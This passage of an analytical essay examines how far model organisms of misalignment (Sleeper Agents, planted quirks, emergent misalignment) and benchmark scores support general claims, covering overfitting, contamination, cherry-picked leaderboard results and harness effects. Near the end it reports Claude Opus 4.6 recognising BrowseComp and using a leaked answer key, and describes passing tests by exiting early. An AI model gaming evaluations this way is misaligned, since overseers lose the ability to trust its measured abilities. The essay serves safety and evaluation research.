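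Five cases are too few to settle the general question. Suppose that two of the five regularities had been derived from a cause, and that only those two had survived. Even if survival had nothing to do with derivation, that match would occur by chance one time in ten. The cases are also not a random sample, because researchers tend to study striking effects and publish remedies that work. The record may therefore leave out other null results like Golechha's. Several of the experiments on misalignment also share authors, test questions and base models, so they are not fully independent.

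A better study would list regularities, some derived from a cause and some only observed, and test them all against the same changes to training. For each combination, the researchers would write down in advance whether they expected the behaviour to survive, then test for it with and without cues from the training data.

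## Models built on purpose as counterexamples

Researchers also build model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour rather than to lose it. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, Hubinger compares this to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments meant for people. He leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety measures. He admits that results in mice often don't transfer to humans, and that results from model organisms may not transfer either.

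The term "model organism", borrowed from biology, fits language models trained to misbehave only loosely. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the house mouse, that is convenient to keep and already well understood. A language model trained to misbehave is closer to a disease model, such as a mouse bred to develop tumours. The mouse's tumours may differ from human ones in ways that matter for treatment.

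A 2026 classification sorts model organisms by purpose. Researchers build a *worst-case* organism to test a safety method on a problem made as hard as possible. A password-locked model, for example, shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and testers try to bring out the ability without the password. If they succeed, they infer that the method would also work on ordinary models. This inference requires good reason to think that the organism is at least as hard as the real case.

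Researchers make a *natural* organism by changing a realistic training process in a plausible way and seeing what happens. Emergent misalignment is the usual example. If a failure appears, they infer that similar training could produce it in practice. This inference is stronger the closer the experiment is to what developers do.

Builders of a *constructed* organism train directly for the property they want to study, such as pursuing a hidden goal, even if no developer would train a model that way. They hope to learn how a model would behave if it acquired the property in some other way. This is the most demanding use of an organism, because the organism has to resemble the real case in ways that nobody trained for.

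### How one built model can undermine a safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that its assistant has no hidden harmful behaviour because it went through standard safety training and then behaved well in tests. A built model can undermine this claim as follows:

1. The claim rests on a regularity: models that go through this training and behave well in these tests have no hidden harmful behaviour.
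2. Somebody builds a model that goes through the same training, behaves well in the same tests and still has such a behaviour.
3. The regularity is therefore not universal.
4. The developer needs another premise to explain why its assistant is different from the built model.

The argument is valid, but a developer may find it easy to supply the extra premise. For instance, if the built model's behaviour came from tampered training data, the developer could produce evidence that nobody tampered with its own data. The developer could also dispute step 2, for example by showing that the built model is so damaged that ordinary ability tests would have exposed it.

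The standard case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted harmful behaviour in language models and found that it could survive standard safety training. According to *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), such training often failed to remove the behaviour. The training included reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought the training obviously could not remove the behaviour, while the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, because the outcome depended heavily on model size. The behaviour was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest.

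In later work, MacDiarmid's reward-hacking models developed misalignment that nobody had planted, and it also partly survived safety training. The objection about damage applies only weakly to *Sleeper Agents*. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) says Hubinger's team reported changes of only about 1% to 6%, in both directions, on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the team did not report general chat quality.

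### From "can be built" to "will arise"

How often ordinary training would produce such a model is a separate question. For a harmful behaviour to remain after safety training, it has to arise and then survive:

P(remains) = P(arises) × P(survives, given that it arises).

*Sleeper Agents* tests whether behaviour deliberately trained into a model survives safety training. Hubinger says his team studied the consequences of having such a model and had relatively little to say about how likely one was. Suppose such behaviour survives safety training 90% of the time. The experiment is compatible with it remaining in 0.09% of models, if it arises in one in 1,000, or in 45%, if it arises in half.

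The team had two dangers in mind, sabotage and deceptive alignment, and the experiment's results apply better to sabotage. A saboteur who tampered with a model's training would also plant the behaviour, so the organism closely resembles the real case. How likely this is to happen depends on who has access and what they want. In deceptive alignment, a model develops an aim of its own and behaves well during training in order to pursue that aim later. The behaviour would then have a different origin, and its chance of surviving safety training might also differ.

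Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) estimates the likelihood of deceptive alignment by breaking it into three underlying factors, which it rates from plausible to very likely. It reports that researchers had seen systems learn an unintended goal that fitted their training but, as of April 2025, had not seen this produce a long-term goal. The paper treats this gap in the evidence as a source of great uncertainty, which seems right, since no model built on purpose could fill it.

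Once someone has built a model that shows a behaviour, the behaviour can no longer be ruled out on the grounds that models of this kind are incapable of it. How likely it is to arise without being deliberately trained in depends partly on how much the builder had to do. A behaviour that appears after a small change to ordinary training, and that the training would reward, is more likely to arise in practice than one that required thousands of examples written for the purpose.

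### The model organism lottery

One model organism is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, but showing that a safety method works on model organisms takes many, because its success may depend on how they were made. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) investigated this for interpretability methods, which examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Earlier studies had found that these methods easily uncovered planted behaviours. The team suspected that this regularity came from the usual way of making model organisms.

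They trained 61 models, starting from two base models with about a billion parameters each. Every organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes (such as a correct oven temperature of 450°F), favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of military matters. The team used seven training techniques. Six of them add the quirk to a finished model by one of three methods, either with quirk data alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in:

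- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other;
- fine-tuning on conversations that show the quirk;
- fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles, that convey it indirectly.

The remaining technique, integrated DPO, mixes the quirk data into the preference training the model would have had anyway, where it makes up less than 2.5% of the total. This is closer to how a quirk might arise in ordinary development.

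A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, rates on held-out prompts were within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On average, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts.

The team then tried to find each quirk from activations on text unrelated to it. They used four methods:

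- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, from which a further model guesses the quirk.
- Activation steering exaggerates the difference between the organism and the original model while the organism writes, and a model guesses the quirk from the resulting text.
- The logit lens translates activations directly into the words they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for differences between layers.

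(They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, but only one of twelve organisms scored above the noise.)

The table gives logit lens results for the submarine quirk in one of the base models, OLMo 2. The last column is the average probability that the lens gave to relevant words at the final layer.

| Training technique | Military prompts answered with submarines | Probability on relevant words |
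|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The easiest organism to read scored about twenty times as high as the hardest, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. The original model already mentioned them on 20.7% of these prompts.

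The ranking of techniques changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between base models. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with activation oracles and steering. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four, although earlier work had suggested that mixing reliably hides a quirk. Changing the source of the training data changed the scores for the submarine quirk. Changing the order of the data made little difference, but the team tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to find in any case.

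They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher". Each student started from the other base model and learned either from an organism or from a model that the team had instructed, rather than trained, to show the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time in their students, although the students showed it about as often. When the teacher was DPO-trained, the oracles identified the student's quirk only 5.6% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easy to detect in organisms partly because the organisms' training data have an unnatural style, which a student does not pick up from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

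These results weaken the inference from worst-case organisms. If a planted quirk is easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, finding the first is weak evidence that an auditor could find the second. The best results also came from comparing an organism with the model it was made from, and the auditor of a new commercial model may have no clean version to use. The models were small, so how far the results extend to larger ones is unknown. The quirks were also harmless, and two organisms that show a quirk equally often may still differ in other ways.

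### Are the organisms damaged?

The blog post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compares model organisms with their original models on knowledge, following instructions, needless refusals and the coherence of their preferences. Most organisms still did well on knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably and had less coherent preferences. Some also repeated their training data unprompted. In one group, 15.2% of answers mentioned fictional names from the training documents, often in reply to questions unrelated to AI. An organism like this might be easy to catch for reasons that would not apply to a real deceptive model.

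One commenter on the post replied that most of this evidence was weak. In this commenter's view, the organisms are about as good at being assistants as before, and their intended quirks are just more conspicuous than they should be in an auditing test. The commenter thought this mattered for building harder auditing tests but not for research on emergent misalignment. Some of the organisms had stopped using their reasoning format properly. Another commenter, who had helped build them, said this was probably because the builders had deliberately trained them without it.

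Wang and colleagues measured the damage and tested whether it affects what auditors find. They studied 80 published model organisms, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, these models achieved 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. Retraining them with DPO on the same rules repaired much of the damage, so the rules themselves had not caused that damage.

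Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's knowledge (correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61), so damage does not always make a quirk easier to find. In a new set of medical models with planted biases, the Jacobian lens detected more of a racial bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more chat quality. These are correlations, and they do not claim that damage caused the differences.

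They suggest a way to limit the damage, which is to average the organism's parameters with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(organism).

In one model with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, and the bias became too weak only when *q* was 0.6 or lower. Medical accuracy and natural-looking reasoning recovered as *q* fell. Wang and colleagues add that their measures are only proxies for realism, and that people building model organisms could optimise for them too hard, an example of Goodhart's law.

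### What would justify transfer to ordinary models

If a result holds for organisms made in different ways, that is a reason to expect it to transfer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the same unrelated prompts. These rates are similar, but so are the three datasets, so the agreement might not extend to organisms made from other kinds of data.

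Testing several kinds of failure also helps show whether a result is specific to one behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests one family of training methods on four kinds of organism, which showed emergent misalignment, reliance on irrelevant cues, reward hacking and sycophancy. A result could still be specific to one way of making organisms, unless each behaviour is produced with several techniques.

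A few techniques are a small sample in any case. If a method succeeds on organisms from three techniques, the formula for zero failures gives

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63,

so it could still fail for up to 63% of techniques. Even that bound assumes that somebody drew the three at random from a defined population of techniques, which nobody has done.

A second reason is that realistic training leaves fewer differences that could invalidate the inference. Integrated DPO makes training more realistic, but it changes only one stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks introduced earlier in training to be harder to detect, though they have not tested this.

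Similar internal mechanisms would be even stronger evidence, since two models can behave alike for different reasons. Soligo and colleagues had found nearly the same internal direction in several misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports this similarity among models trained on advice or general conversation, but not between those models and ones trained on code. When the researchers removed the misalignment direction of a model trained on bad medical advice from its own activations, it became less misaligned. When they instead removed the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code, the medical-advice model became more misaligned. A treatment developed on one model organism could therefore make another more misaligned.

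*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that whether a mechanism found in one model tells us about unexamined models should depend on factors known to shape models, such as their size, depth and training data. Checking that a model organism works like an ordinary model with the same behaviour is also difficult in practice, because researchers often build organisms when they have no ordinary model with that behaviour. They could still test their construction methods on behaviours that occur naturally. For example, they could plant sycophancy in one model and see whether what they learn predicts how sycophancy works in an ordinary sycophantic model.

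### When nobody manages to build one

If researchers try to build a counterexample and fail, the failure is some evidence for the regularity. Its strength depends on how likely they were to succeed if a counterexample was possible. Call that chance *s*. Since an attempt must fail if no counterexample is possible, each independent failure multiplies the odds that none is possible by

1 / (1 − s).

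If *s* is 0.2, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.25, and ten independent failures multiply them by about 9. If *s* is 0.9, a single failure multiplies them by 10. Failure is therefore the strongest evidence when a skilled team has built similar organisms before and has a strong incentive to succeed. Ten attempts with the same technique may provide little more evidence than one, because they could all fail for the same reason. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, so outsiders may not know how many there were.

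The size of the models matters too. Safety training removed the planted behaviour from the smallest models Hubinger's team tested, but not from the largest. Had the team tested only the smallest, they might have concluded that safety training generally removes such behaviour. Similarly, a failure to build a model organism from a model with a billion parameters is weak evidence about far more capable models, especially if the behaviour requires planning or concealment that the small model cannot manage.

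## The record of benchmarks under repeated use and deliberate attack

Every benchmark relies on the regularity that a model with a higher score is a better model. Few regularities have been challenged by as many skilled people. Thousands of developers try to raise their scores, and some researchers design tests specifically to make good models fail. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises the usual worry that competition invites gaming, and that over time researchers may build models that exploit quirks of the test data. The history of benchmarks is a natural experiment on whether this happens.

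### Why reusing a test should mislead

A test score is a fair estimate of a model's performance on new cases only if the model does not depend on the test items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains how this fails in practice. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the test data, and further changes can raise the score without improving its performance on new cases.

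In theory the damage could be severe. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compare two cases. If someone fixes *k* models in advance and scores them all on *n* items, the largest error in any score is on the order of

√(log k / n).

If someone designs each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can reach the order of

√(k / n).

For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, these formulas give about 0.03 and 0.32. An error of the second size would make the test useless.

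In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a simulated coin toss, so any classifier would average 50% accuracy on new examples. They used half for training and held out the other half for testing. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard deviation, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves.

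By luck, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks, and their correlation with the label in the test half averages only about 0.015. When the classifier adds up all 500, the total favours the right answer by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4 (the square root of 500). A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time, which gives the classifier's 63% accuracy. The analyst mistakenly used the same data to choose the attributes and to grade the result.

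Someone could cheat on a leaderboard without any training data. Suppose the leaderboard scores answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The cheat submits 1,000 random sets of answers, reverses every set that scores below half, and then submits the majority answer to each question. These majority answers would score about 60%.

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a defence that limits what the analyst learns from the test data. If a result on the training data roughly matches the test data, the analyst learns only that it does. Otherwise the analyst receives an answer with random noise added. In the experiment above, this prevented the false result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a competition leaderboard with a similar purpose. But Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than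 about *n*² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and adapts each question to the earlier answers. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents an attack that affects its own leaderboard algorithm differently from earlier ones, both in theory and in practice.

### New tests for old models

For years, few people used such defences. Developers downloaded the popular test sets and scored their models on them as often as they liked. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the effect on two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories. The team built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as possible, with the same image sources and labelling instructions.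 They then retested models from the whole period.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
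| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equalled about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues divided the fall in score into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test items, and the distribution gap from any systematic difference between the old and new images. Sampling error was too small to matter, at about one point either way. To separate the other two, the team compared earlier models with later ones. Later models had benefited from more years of feedback from the old test, so they should have lost the most if adaptation caused the fall, but they lost the least. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points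 on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The team also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely explanation for the fall.

Whether later models held up better depends on how the loss is measured. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of the much older cuda-convnet only doubled. A small adaptivity gap could also have grown unnoticed if later models were more robust for other reasons. Neither point changes the finding that the ranking held.

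Two image benchmarks might be a special case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for the same effect in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where anyone can compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used to score entries during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Competitors do not know which items are in which part. If they adapt their models to the public scores, those scores should end up higher than the private ones.

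The team looked most closely at the 34 competitions that scored entries by accuracy. Public and private scores agreed closely across all entries in every competition but one, where the organisers confirmed that the split between public and private test data had not been properly random. Among the top tenth of entries, two more competitions showed a substantial gap. One had test data from only seven people, and the other had a public test of 90 items. In the rest, the gap was typically below one point. Small deviations were still more common than chance would produce, particularly among the best entries, so some adaptation probably took place.

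Automatic searches for better training settings show a similar pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches that chose settings using one set of data and checked them on another. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, meaning they never replaced a setting with one that scored better on the first set but worse on the second.

### Why the rankings survived

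Mania and colleagues explain much of this by the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. If models with the same accuracies had made independent mistakes, that figure would have been only 62%. Because the models are so similar, a test set that is easy for one will be easy for most of the others, so testing many of them carries little more risk of overfitting to the test set than testing a few.

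Even without the similarity between models, the risk of overfitting was modest as long as people chose the models in advance. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 such models, all to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Similarity raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues expect that several other factors also limit overfitting, including that developers mostly pay attention to models that beat the previous best, and that a test with many categories is harder to overfit.

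This protection exists because ordinary competitors start from the same published methods and software, which makes their models alike. The thousand random answer sets in the cheat's attack would be as unlike one another as possible, so the protection would not apply. The Kaggle study claims only that substantial overfitting is unlikely to occur *naturally*.

Hardt worked on most of these studies. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also called *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings, unlike scores, carry over to new data. In one test of this view, researchers assembled ImageNot, a deliberately messy collection of web images that matches ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs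 ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In Haavelmo's terms, the ranking has more autonomy than the scores.

*Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, argues that a statement such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false in any scientifically useful sense, because the figure changes so much with the choice of images. The chapter also gives a case where a ranking of methods failed to carry over to new tasks. In the 1990s, a method called the support vector machine matched neural networks at reading handwritten digits, which contributed to a loss of interest in neural networks. The advantage of neural networks became clear only with later benchmarks such as ImageNet. According to the chapter, researchers still poorly understand how different a new task can be before the old ranking fails.

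However, *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), which reviews Hardt's argument, notes that rankings are stable only if all the models have trained on the same data. Unlike ImageNet models, language models do not meet this condition.

### Practice, leaks and faulty questions

Language model developers each collect their own text from the internet and choose their own examples for post-training, so outsiders cannot tell how much a model was trained on the kind of question a test contains. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues named this problem "training on the test task" in 2024. It can arise even if no one has seen the test. A developer who expects a multiple-choice medical exam might train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice medical questions. This is legitimate, but it makes the score hard to compare with that of a model without such training.

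Hardt's article recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all have had the same practice. Suppose model A scores 62% and model B 58%, but after this fine-tuning A scores 66% and B 71%. A's original lead would then have come from better preparation. Testers need permission to fine-tune each model, which developers of closed models may not give. The method also measures performance after further training, so someone who plans to use the models without it may still prefer A.

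Contamination, in which test items or their answers reach the model, is the more familiar problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three routes. Related examples, such as two scans of the same patient, may end up on both sides of the split between training and test data. Test items may be near-copies of training items, which a search for identical text will miss. Information may also leak through the scores when someone queries the same test repeatedly, which is the route Dwork and colleagues studied. The record so far suggests that this third route has done less harm than people feared. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the field should treat leakage as the most important pitfall and recommends time-limited competitions with new tasks.

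Contamination is hard for outsiders to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a test in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the missing text, which would be hard to do unless the questions had appeared in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no method that reliably detects all kinds of contamination.

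A provider can also raise its ranking by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some providers had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a provider tests 25 equally good versions and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. According to Landgrebe and Smith, Singh's group also found that the site showed proprietary models to visitors more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the developers of proprietary models more data about what visitors like.

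Kaggle's format guards against selecting a version that scored well by luck, because a fresh private test decides the winner. A leaderboard without such a test shows the lucky score uncorrected.

Sometimes the test items are faulty. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from a public software project and checks the model's repair with the project's automated tests. Developers commonly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and the best systems scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these results after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. According to Landgrebe and Smith, 59.4% of those problems had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct repairs.

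OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it examined, which is 82 problems in a benchmark of 500. A model that failed all 82 but solved everything else would score 83.6%, so there was little left to measure in the best systems. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined problems that a model had failed, and flawed items make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If 2% of a test's items are impossible to pass and a model solves 90% of the rest, impossible items make up 17% of its failures. If it solves 99% of the rest, they make up 67%.

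The same audit found evidence of contamination, since models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference repairs from memory. Contamination raises scores and tests that reject correct repairs lower them, but the two problems can also combine. If a test accepts only the reference repair, a model that remembers it passes, while a model that works out a different, equally correct repair fails.

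SWE-bench Pro draws partly on private code to make contamination less likely. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith point out that its tasks are also longer and harder, so the gap does not measure contamination alone.

Telling these problems apart matters because each needs a different remedy.

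| Problem | What happens on new items of the same kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score falls | Private or newly written items |
| Practice with the task | The score holds up, but may not extend to other tasks | The same practice for every model |
| Publishing only the best of many versions | The score falls by about the amount of luck in the selection | Publication of every result, or one final test on fresh items |
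| Faulty items | The fault returns if the same process produced the new items | Expert review of items, including ones that models pass |

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using many different tests at once, because this makes gaming harder, and advises against reducing the results to one number. Benchmarks for language models often do so anyway, and Hardt's article explains why the resulting ranking can be unstable. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by how many rivals they beat across three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by two wins to one. Two weak models are then added. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where B still comes first. B now leads by seven wins to six, although neither A nor B has changed.

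### Tests made from a model's failures

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *PhysicsBench* (2026) recounts that models passed the score of non-expert humans on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year. Researchers responded by introducing the harder SuperGLUE. Some researchers have tried to keep tests difficult by building them from current models' failures, a method known as adversarial data collection.

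HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, tests whether a model can choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. A program generated wrong endings, another model tried to detect them, and the program repeatedly replaced those that were easily detected with ones the model misclassified. People chose the right ending more than 95% of the time, while the best models of the day scored below 48%. For Adversarial NLI, Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write the difficult examples. Each writer received a passage and tried to write a statement whose relation to it the model would misclassify, such as one that contradicted the passage but that the model labelled as following from it. Other people checked the successful statements. The team ran three rounds, using stronger models in the later ones.

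The main objection to this method is that it distorts comparisons. Suppose two models are each right about 75.6% of items, the average for the ImageNet classifiers in Mania's study, and a test keeps only the items that the first model gets wrong. The first model scores zero. The second scores 75.6% if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but only about 31% if the two agree as often as typical ImageNet classifiers did (85% of the time). A low score on such a test may therefore mean only that a model makes many of the same mistakes as the model the test's designers set out to defeat.

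Selecting items that models fail also selects faulty items, as the arithmetic for SWE-bench shows, so other people need to check them. With that check, an adversarial test is good evidence that a particular model has a weakness, but poor evidence of how often the weakness matters in ordinary use, because somebody searched for the worst cases.

Such a test also does not show that the weakness will last. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about as high as people do. Language models had stopped failing most of the items long before then, but they had trailed people on the test for about four years. GPT-4's score refuted the claim that language models could not match people at this task, but it did not show that they had acquired general common sense, which HellaSwag was meant to measure.

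### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to another grid. Most people find many of the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for five years.

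In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. In March 2026 it introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments where the system gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting. People can solve all of these environments. The foundation reports ARC-AGI-3 scores on environments that it does not publish.

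| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every provider, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view over a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test.

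Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Astra's 62.7% is the fairer comparison with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, since nobody has shown how the older model would score with an equally well-fitted harness. The 99.9% is the relevant score for whether a system built on Astra can solve these environments. The 37-point difference also shows that a score is a property of the whole arrangement, as Cartwright's account of nomological machines suggests, and that a claim about what "the model" cannot do may be about its harness.

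In March, ARC-AGI-3 was strong evidence that leading models could not explore an unfamiliar environment as people do. It gave no reason to expect this to last, and within six months it had largely stopped being true. The later scores do not show that a system that passes the test has human-like general intelligence, and the foundation says it is not claiming this about Astra. Keeping the test environments hidden protects against contamination, but it does not stop developers from training on the same kind of task. They had known the format since March at the latest, so some of the gain may have come from practice with similar environments.

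### Can a fixed test support claims about open environments?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no benchmark can show how well a model will perform in human life. A fixed benchmark is a sample from a fixed distribution of cases. A high score shows that a model makes few errors on that distribution, and statistical theory extends this to future cases only if they come from the same distribution. In their view, cases in human life never meet this condition, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.

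They base this on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time for a single case equals the average over all cases, and many processes are not. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player's money shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. A benchmark likewise averages over many separate items, while an AI agent at work goes through one long sequence of events in which an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

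The evidence from ImageNet supports part of this argument. Recht and colleagues tried hard to sample new photographs from the original distribution, and scores still fell by 11 points or more. If a score drops even when the test is carefully replicated, there is little reason to trust it in a hospital or an office. But this means only that good performance in new conditions is not guaranteed, not that performance will be bad. Most of the ImageNet models were still right far more often than not on the new photographs.

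Landgrebe and Smith accept a version of this point. They believe that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they concede that faulty benchmarks are no evidence for that belief, since a faulty test does not show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent. They also predict that machines will fail to cope with tests that evaluators constantly renew with material held back from training. The rise in scores from 0.50% to 62.7% on the unpublished environments of ARC-AGI-3 counts against a strong reading of that prediction. They could answer that the environments were new only in detail, and that real surroundings differ in ways no designer would think of. To keep the prediction testable, they would have to say beforehand how new a test must be.

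Even if a benchmark's scores mean little outside the test, its rankings may still identify the better of two models, as they did for image classifiers across many changes of data. For language models, rankings can be used this way only after someone has dealt with differences in how much each model has practised for the test, selective publication, and the instability of combined rankings. Even then, they support only comparative claims. A company can use a sound ranking to choose between two models for answering customers, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether either is safe enough to release, because the better one may still fail too often.

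## Evaluations of models that recognise or exploit the test

A test can stop measuring what it used to measure even if nobody changes it and none of its questions leak into training data. In March 2026 Anthropic reported an example involving BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-research questions. On some items, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the question was unusually specific and looked like part of a benchmark. It guessed that the benchmark was BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model got round the test by using the same ability the test was meant to measure.

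Claude recognised the test and also scored by a route the designers had not intended, but either can happen without the other. A model can recognise a test and still answer it honestly. A model can also earn a pass by writing a program that exits before any tests run, without representing anything about being tested.

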